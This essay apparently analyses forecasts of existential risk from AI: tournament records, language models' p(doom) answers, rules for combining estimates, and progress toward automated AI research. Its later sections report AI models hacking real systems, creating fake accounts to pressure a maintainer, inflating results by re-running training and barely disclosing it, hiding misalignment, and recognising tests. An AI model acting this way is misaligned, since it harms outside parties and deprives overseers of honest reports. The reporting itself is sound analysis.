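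On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that experts are better at forecasting technology in general.

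### Whether a bad forecast of AI progress discredits a low risk estimate

Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little, but four in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even if they share a cause. How much they count against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction depends on why that estimate was low.

Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, for a total risk of 0.4%. If recent progress convinces them that it will certainly arrive, their estimate rises to 2%. For the total to reach 20%, their 2% chance of extinction given arrival would also have to be ten times too low, and an AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics competition is little evidence of that.

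The surprises matter more for someone whose low estimate comes from a general belief that the world changes slowly, as it did for the sceptics in the 2023 exchange. That belief would lead them to expect both slow progress in mathematics and a slow, manageable shift of power from people to machines. Since it misled them about mathematics, it deserves less trust as a guide to how power will shift. But someone who expected rapid progress, and is optimistic because they think governments would contain a dangerous system in time, has no reason to change their estimate because of the olympiad.

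The most accurate participants did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the rest, so accuracy did not favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The best forecasters of benchmarks, hydrogen prices and other short-run outcomes were about as divided over extinction as the worst.

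More questions resolve in 2030, and some should better show whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even if the experts clearly did better, that would mainly be evidence about AGI's arrival and less about its dangers.

Scoring the extinction forecasts themselves would not help either. A common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. People will be able to work out the scores only if humanity survives to 2100, and in that case someone who said 0.38% will have a penalty of about 0.00001 and someone who said 3% will have one of 0.0009. That difference is trivial compared with the penalty for one ordinary mistake, such as the 0.49 for giving 70% to an election result that doesn't happen.

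All evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from other questions, which differ from extinction in more than their timing. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament organisers choose questions with clear terms and checkable answers, which real situations seldom have. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, expressed hope that milestones due within a decade would reveal which experts were reliable. Nearly a decade later, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about risk.

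The tournament results justify giving experts' and superforecasters' estimates more weight than the public's on questions about the next few years. On AI capabilities, the experts' estimates deserve somewhat more weight than the superforecasters'. But on whether a disaster would grow until humanity lost control, neither group has a track record that should persuade anyone who disagrees with it.

### AI systems as forecasters

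AI systems now have forecasting records too, and the best are close to those of the best people. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 100 to a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 to one who gives every event a 50% chance. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October 2026 the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all then happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from certainty.

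The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, which favor a machine that can read everything. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who worries that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but these objections are reasonable.

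Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid the first problem. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, had written in August that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew his opinion of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

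The stricter test is a regular match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

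These results suggest that AI systems' estimates of existential risk deserve about as much weight as superforecasters' estimates, with the same limits. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, during the year, and AI then solved one.

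Alexander also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Most useful questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how likely a takeover is if a company deploys a superintelligence without better safeguards. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

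### What 241 language models answered

Julian Kauk, a psychologist at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, asked language models for their p(doom) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). He used the 2023 Expert Survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment word for word. On 6 November 2026 he put it to models from 33 developers, five times at each level of reasoning a model offers, and analysed the answers of 241 of them. The models had no web access. Each gave a probability, a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right figure, the most likely cause, and an explanation of up to 150 words.

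| | Language models, 2026 | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which removes some random variation, while the researchers answered once, but this can explain only a little of the difference. His reliability figures imply that slightly under half of the variation between single answers came from models answering differently when asked again. Without averaging, the models' answers would still have varied only about a quarter as much as the researchers'.

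Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers at the models' default settings, competition between companies or countries in 10%, and malicious use in hardly any. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, but their figures varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the increase may come from more capable models identifying more danger. It may also come from larger models retaining more of what people worried about AI have written. The price effect would look the same in either case.

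Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimate, though the upper end of their ranges was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium. If the 10% came from working through an argument such as Carlsmith's, extra reasoning should often have moved it. Because it barely moved, it looks more like a figure the models learned in training.

A language model could have learned its answer from the public text it was trained on, which probably includes the question and results of the 2023 survey and many articles that quote Hinton's 10–20% or Amodei's 25%. The middle of the most frequently quoted figures is close to 10%. Developers then train models to give answers that people find reasonable, which could discourage both 0.01% and 90%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and may have influenced others without being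 mentioned. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

He suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. Until someone tries this, the 10% is best read as a summary of what people have written. A user who takes a chatbot's p(doom) of 10% as confirmation of the surveys may be counting the surveys twice.

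The results of forecasting contests don't make the figure from Kauk's models more credible, because the systems that do well in them search for news, divide a question into parts and combine several models, while Kauk's models answered one prompt from memory. The AI forecasters that Harford describes in his article on p(doom) gave a probability of under 5% that about a billion people would die by 2050. That is compatible with a 10% probability of extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, but it shows that there is no single AI estimate to add to the human ones.

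### Three ways to combine estimates

Suppose five people have answered the same question about existential catastrophe with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. Their mean is 21.2% and their median is 5%. A less familiar rule is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

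combined probability = G / (1 + G)

The odds here are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. Their product is about 0.00000053 and its fifth root is 0.0556, which gives a probability of 5.3%. The next table shows how changing one thing about the group affects the three results.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 80% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
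| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| The middle one becomes 10% | 22.2% | 10% | 6.1% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| Two more people say 20% | 20.9% | 20% | 7.9% |

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the five understands the problem correctly but has no idea which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. The mean is also cautious, since a danger that one well-informed person in five considers very probable deserves attention even if the others dismiss it. But the person at 80% supplies three-quarters of the total, and the mean would still be 16% if the other four had all said zero.

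One wild or insincere answer cannot move the median far, and the median still works when people answer 0% or 100%. There is also some evidence for using it, since the median of participants' forecasts in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But the median depends only on the middle of the group. In the table, it doubles when one person changes from 5% to 10%, and stays the same when another changes from one in a thousand to one in a million.

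The geometric mean of odds reflects the tenfold difference between 1% and 0.1% better than the ordinary mean does. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is still 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%.

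The geometric mean of odds also fits well with Bayes' rule, because it gives the same result whether people update before or after combining their estimates. If all five people learn something with a likelihood ratio of three, the result is 14.3% either way. The ordinary mean gives 30% if they update first and 45% if they combine first.

For AI risk, however, the geometric mean of odds has the serious weakness that a single answer of 0% brings the combined figure down to zero, and many researchers in the 2023 survey gave that answer. Even without zeros, the result depends heavily on whether the most sceptical person says one in a thousand or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring implies that we couldn't use any realistic forecasting record to decide which of those two figures to believe. Adamczewski advises using the geometric mean of odds only if extreme forecasts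 should be taken at face value.

One remedy is to trim the extremes first. Raising every answer below 1% to 1%, for instance, takes the five people's combined estimate from 5.3% to 8.1%. Raising every answer below 10% to 10% takes it to 21.1%, almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found a similar match in researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work. He thinks a limit of 10% is far too strict, which suggests that the ordinary mean gives too little weight to confident sceptics. But he calls the choice of limit highly subjective and wouldn't use trimming for a headline result. He chose the median for his own analysis, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

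The median seems the best single description of what a group thinks about AI risk, because it doesn't depend on how people phrase near-zero or near-certain answers. A minister deciding how much to spend on prevention has more reason to look at the mean. A large gap between the two suggests that the group disagrees too much for one number to describe its views. Adamczewski recommends always showing the range of the middle half of the answers, which for the five people is 1% to 20%.

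### How many opinions there really are

All three rules treat the people in a group as independent sources, but often they aren't. In the table's last row, two more people join at 20%. If they are friends of the person who already said 20%, and adopted the figure without studying the question, the group has learned nothing, but its median has still risen from 5% to 20%.

Statisticians have a formula for the effect of shared errors on an average. Suppose that n estimates are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their mean is then only as accurate as the mean of this many independent estimates:

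n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between their errors, r, were 0.5, the 241 language models would be worth two independent opinions. If r were 0.1, they would be worth about ten, and so would the 1,321 researchers. Adding more people then achieves almost nothing, because a group can never be worth more than 1 / r independent opinions. Nobody can measure r for existential risk, since that would require knowing the right answer, but it is probably high for the models because they learn from much of the same text.

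People also share sources. Many safety specialists have read the same arguments and discussed them with each other, and many superforecasters know each other from earlier tournaments. If forty people find the same essay convincing, their estimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty, though shared sources don't make either group wrong.

Two forecasters can also look equally skilled because they share a source. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets, and both people and AI systems saw the market's price before they answered. *The copier line* calculates that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, so most would have done better by copying it. When two forecasters start from the same price, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

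People sensibly take account of others' views, but this makes their estimates harder to combine. Hinton's 10–20% already allows for the views of people who were less worried, so averaging it with their figures counts those views twice. His own impression of over 50% is the right figure for combining independent judgements. Surveys should therefore ask people separately for their own impression and their considered view.

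### Choosing the group

The choice of group usually changes the estimate at least as much as the choice of rule. Switching from the median to the mean roughly triples the estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, raises it by about a third among the existential-risk specialists at the February 2026 summit, and makes almost no difference for Kauk's models. The specialists' median is five times the researchers'. At 25%, it is also 66 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, though some of that gap is because the superforecasters were asked only about extinction.

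Combining the groups' estimates still requires someone to decide how much each group should count. The mean is 17% if each of the 1,321 researchers and 59 specialists counts equally, and 25% if the two groups count equally. Someone who thinks the specialists know most will prefer 25%, while someone who thinks only worried people take such jobs will prefer 17%, or leave the specialists out. Both are judging who is credible, and that judgement often depends on how dangerous they already think AI is.

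For ordinary questions, results can show whose estimates deserve more weight. In Wilson's summer match, a team of the ten best bots finished level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. The organisers could pick the ten best from the bots' results on hundreds of questions. No one can rank people this way on existential risk, so the weights have to come from reasons such as relevant knowledge, independence from others in the group and the quality of the argument behind the number.

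The choice of group can also determine what a government does. In the earlier example of the minister, a year's delay was worthwhile if the risk was above 2%. The researchers' median and mean are both above that threshold, and so are the specialists'. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 was also above it, but the superforecasters' median was not.

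## Whether views should converge as AI nears expert-level research ability

If new evidence brought the groups' estimates together, how much weight each group deserves would matter less. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and their progress might show which group was right about the risk. Probability theory gives some reason to expect this, but only under conditions that the evidence about AI partly fails to meet.

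### When shared evidence makes opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors will come to agree if they keep seeing the same evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a formal version. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities over an endless series of observations, of which both have seen the first t. The distance between their opinions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event C in the rest of the series:

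d(t) = largest value, over all C, of |P(C | x₁, …, xₜ) − Q(C | x₁, …, xₜ)|

If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then d(t) shrinks to zero with probability 1 under P. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this result doesn't require the two people to share a prior or know each other's views.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose one person gives this claim a 1% chance and another gives it 30%, and both think the only alternative is that nine in ten ravens are black. Each black raven they see multiplies their odds for the claim by 10/9. After 100 black ravens in a row, both give the claim more than a 99% chance.

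*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that opinions essentially can't merge without the condition about impossible events. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of exactly 0% will stay there whatever happens, while someone at one in a million could in principle change their mind. Many researchers answered 0% in the 2023 Expert Survey, though some were probably rounding.

The two people must also see the same observations, and the public doesn't see what AI companies see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative. Even if the company had published everything, views might not converge soon, because the theorem describes the long run and sets no rate of convergence. Ravens are plentiful and each one is a new test, but superhuman AI will arrive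 only once. The theorem allows two people to disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 until the last day of the century, and to agree only the next day.

### Two people at 1% and 30%

Shared evidence can push opinions further apart long before they merge. The table shows where the sceptic, who starts at 1%, and his colleague, who starts at 30%, end up for different likelihood ratios if they agree exactly about the strength of every new finding.

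| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Colleague | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.1% | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 53 |
| 10 | 9% | 81% | 72 |
| 231 | 70% | 99% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% | 9 |

The gap is widest at a ratio of about 15 and returns to its original size only at 231. If each new finding doubled the odds of catastrophe, it would take eight independent findings to bring them closer together than they started. A journalist who interviewed them after the fourth would conclude that the evidence was polarising them, even though they had agreed about all four.

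If two groups both start with risk estimates below 50%, reassuring evidence immediately narrows the gap between them. Any convergence may therefore be due to good news, even if neither group has persuaded the other.

The odds are a better guide to what has happened. The colleague's odds are 42 times the sceptic's in every row of the table. If that multiple changes, the two people must have seen different evidence or disagreed about what it meant.

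### When they read the evidence differently

Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose that a new model behaves perfectly in a long series of safety tests. The sceptic thinks that a safe model would do this 90% of the time, and that a model with dangerous aims would usually give itself away, passing only 30% of the time. His likelihood ratio for danger is therefore one third, and his estimate falls from 1% to 0.3%. His colleague thinks that a safe model would make some honest mistakes and pass 80% of the time, while a dangerous one would recognise the tests and pass 96% of the time. Her ratio is 1.2, so her estimate rises from 30% to 34%.

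If a perfect score makes danger more likely, as she believes, a failure must make it less likely, and on her numbers a failed test would reduce her estimate to 8%. That might be sensible if the failure was a clumsy mistake, but not if testers had caught the model sabotaging their work. People who treat both good and bad behaviour as signs of danger should already have had a higher estimate. She could more defensibly say that passing the tests shows almost nothing either way.

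Some evidence supports this position. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at noticing when they are being tested. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". A test that can't tell the two apart has a likelihood ratio close to one, which means its result should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a model is misaligned.

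The sceptic could accept this and stop treating good test results as reassurance. He and his colleague would then agree about the tests but keep their estimates of 1% and 30%. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem doesn't imply that these estimates will converge, because it is about predictions of future observations. Two people can agree about everything a model will do in tests and still disagree about why it does it.

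### What stronger research ability would settle

An AI system with expert-level research ability would show that such systems can exist and when they arrived, which would largely settle Carlsmith's first premise. It would leave open whether the system shared its developers' aims, and whether companies and governments would notice and contain a failure.

Whether the arrival of powerful AI would bring the sceptic and his colleague closer together depends on how they reached their estimates. The colleague's 30% might come from a 75% chance that powerful AI arrives and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does. The sceptic's 1% might come from a 5% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. When the AI arrives, they move to 40% and 20% respectively, and most of their disagreement in odds disappears. But the sceptic's 1% might instead come from a 50% chance of arrival and a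 2% chance of catastrophe. In that case, the colleague moves to 40% and the sceptic only to 2%, which leaves them further apart in percentage points. The second kind of sceptic seems common among participants in the 2023 exchange, since neither side expected AI that solved new maths problems to change its estimate much.

Better research ability could also affect the unsettled questions, but people disagree about the direction. An optimist might expect automated researchers to solve alignment problems that have defeated people. Pistillo and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned AI agent doing a company's research could influence how the next model is trained and sabotage its tests, so that each generation inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the last. The researchers Field interviewed already disagreed about what would happen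 once AI automated its own development, so reaching that point may create new disagreements as well as resolve existing ones.

### How close AI is to expert-level research

The most widely quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people hired to attempt it. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

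METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained, and that the human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Models also do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

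Statistical reanalyses of the earlier data support the trend more than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed how the calculation treats uncertain human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that the difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon depends on where it starts. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as ones that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

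AI does much worse at research that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, asked each to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjusting for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older ideas, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Newer models that had probably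 read the human paper during training did better but still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult for them too.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

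AI can greatly speed up research before it reaches expert level in everything. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. According to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The change that is supposed to make views converge has therefore begun, but people still choose Anthropic's research directions and approve its main decisions.

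### What real incidents reveal about alignment

Several incidents in 2026 bear more directly on whether AI systems do what their developers want. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

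In another incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, though when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

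A worried reader can correctly point out that the model could recognise the harm and caused it anyway. A sceptic can reply, also correctly, that people had set the models a hacking task, switched off some safeguards and connected them to the internet, and that the institute found no resulting harm. The incidents seem to be fairly strong evidence that present training doesn't reliably produce models that act on the values they express. They are much weaker evidence that models will seek power for themselves, because in each case the model was pursuing a task people had given it.

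In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. Training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. To tell which, researchers would need a version of the scenario that the models didn't recognise as a test.

Epoch AI's research test found a milder failure of the same kind. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This situation is more typical than a misconfigured hacking test, and it matters for automated research because people would have to catch such tricks in a huge volume of work.

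Some evidence also bears on whether institutions would notice problems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. The monitors may filter out the harmless cases, and the incidents companies disclosed this year show that they found some problems, but nobody can count the ones they missed.

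### How far forecasters have moved

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel measures convergence directly by surveying many of the same people repeatedly. Its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered automated AI research and asked for a forecast of the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, so the jump was less impressive than it looked.

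Forecasts also varied widely around the median, with a quarter of superforecasters having expected at least 60% by 2030. Even people with similar forecasts often had incompatible reasons for them. Some thought that spending on data centres would keep growing because of a financial bubble, and others because AI agents would earn companies a lot of money. Their forecasts would stop agreeing once the bubble burst or the agents earned that money.

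The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panel members answered on a ten-level scale on which a "technology of the century", such as electricity, is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. The table uses averages from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

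| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters, the two groups that follow AI most closely, fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

It is less clear whether views converged within each group. The share of experts whose single most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests some clustering. But over nine months in which AI beat many expectations, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. These figures don't show whether the overall spread within each group narrowed.

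Experts and superforecasters now also give similar dates for artificial general intelligence. They were asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The public was again further from both groups on when AI will reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, with a median of 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

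METR's report on Anthropic caused a larger shift in a smaller group. Several staff at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, publish separate forecasts. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The speed-up they inferred from METR's findings had a probability of less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their earlier model.

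Others had expected the speed-up, so they had less reason to change their views. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made only minor changes and told readers making major ones that they had previously made a mistake. Shared evidence should bring people's views closer in this way, with those it surprises most changing their views the most.

But Naam (2026) did not accept the evidence as a guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Naam thinks real-world performance is falling further behind forecasts, while Lifland and colleagues think progress is overtaking their forecast. They rely on different company data, and outsiders can't examine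 most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

People can also overreact to surprises. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a model had already reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast now looks quite good.

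### Agreement on timelines and agreement on risk

The published results from the fourth and eighth waves don't include a probability of extinction, and the scale of importance measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10. Experts and superforecasters give almost the same dates for artificial general intelligence, yet 70% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

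Disagreement about risk is also common among people who expect automated research very soon. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to hand over the whole research process to AI between 2027 and 2028. Yet estimates of doom vary widely even among staff at Anthropic, and at the February 2026 summit, specialists' expected dates explained very little of the variation in their risk estimates. Klainerman cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, who had declined to give a number in March, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving and Williams may have very similar timelines to those of colleagues who give much lower figures.

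Agreement about dates is still useful. Governments can't sensibly plan if one adviser expects automated research in 2027 and another in 2060.

### Three mathematicians and the same results

The distinguished mathematicians Jacob Tsimerman, Timothy Gowers and Sergiu Klainerman drew very different conclusions from the same evidence of AI's progress in their field. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, using as many as 10,000 agents. On 6 October it released hundreds more AI-written papers.

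Tsimerman had made up his mind before the autumn's results, which fitted what he expected and so gave him little reason to change his estimate. In July, on the day he received a Fields Medal, he said he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he considers it the most important issue of our time. According to Gowers, he left mathematics because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He had also written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies ways this might happen. In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will skip peer review so that it can publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

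Klainerman accepts that many of the AI's results are correct but denies that they support Tsimerman's forecast that AI will soon be superhuman at mathematics. He calls that forecast as irresponsible as predictions of extinction. He argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois later explained why, and created a theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far done work like Abel's and has not shown it can do work like Galois's.

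Tsimerman, by contrast, said that nearly all of mathematical research consists of solving problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). If he is right, AI that solves famous problems has nearly mastered the profession, whereas on Klainerman's view it has mastered the part that is easiest to automate. They disagree about the likelihood ratio because they already disagreed about mathematics, and another hundred AI proofs would not settle that earlier disagreement. Klainerman would find it much harder to dismiss a new theory as fruitful as Galois's, invented by AI without human direction.

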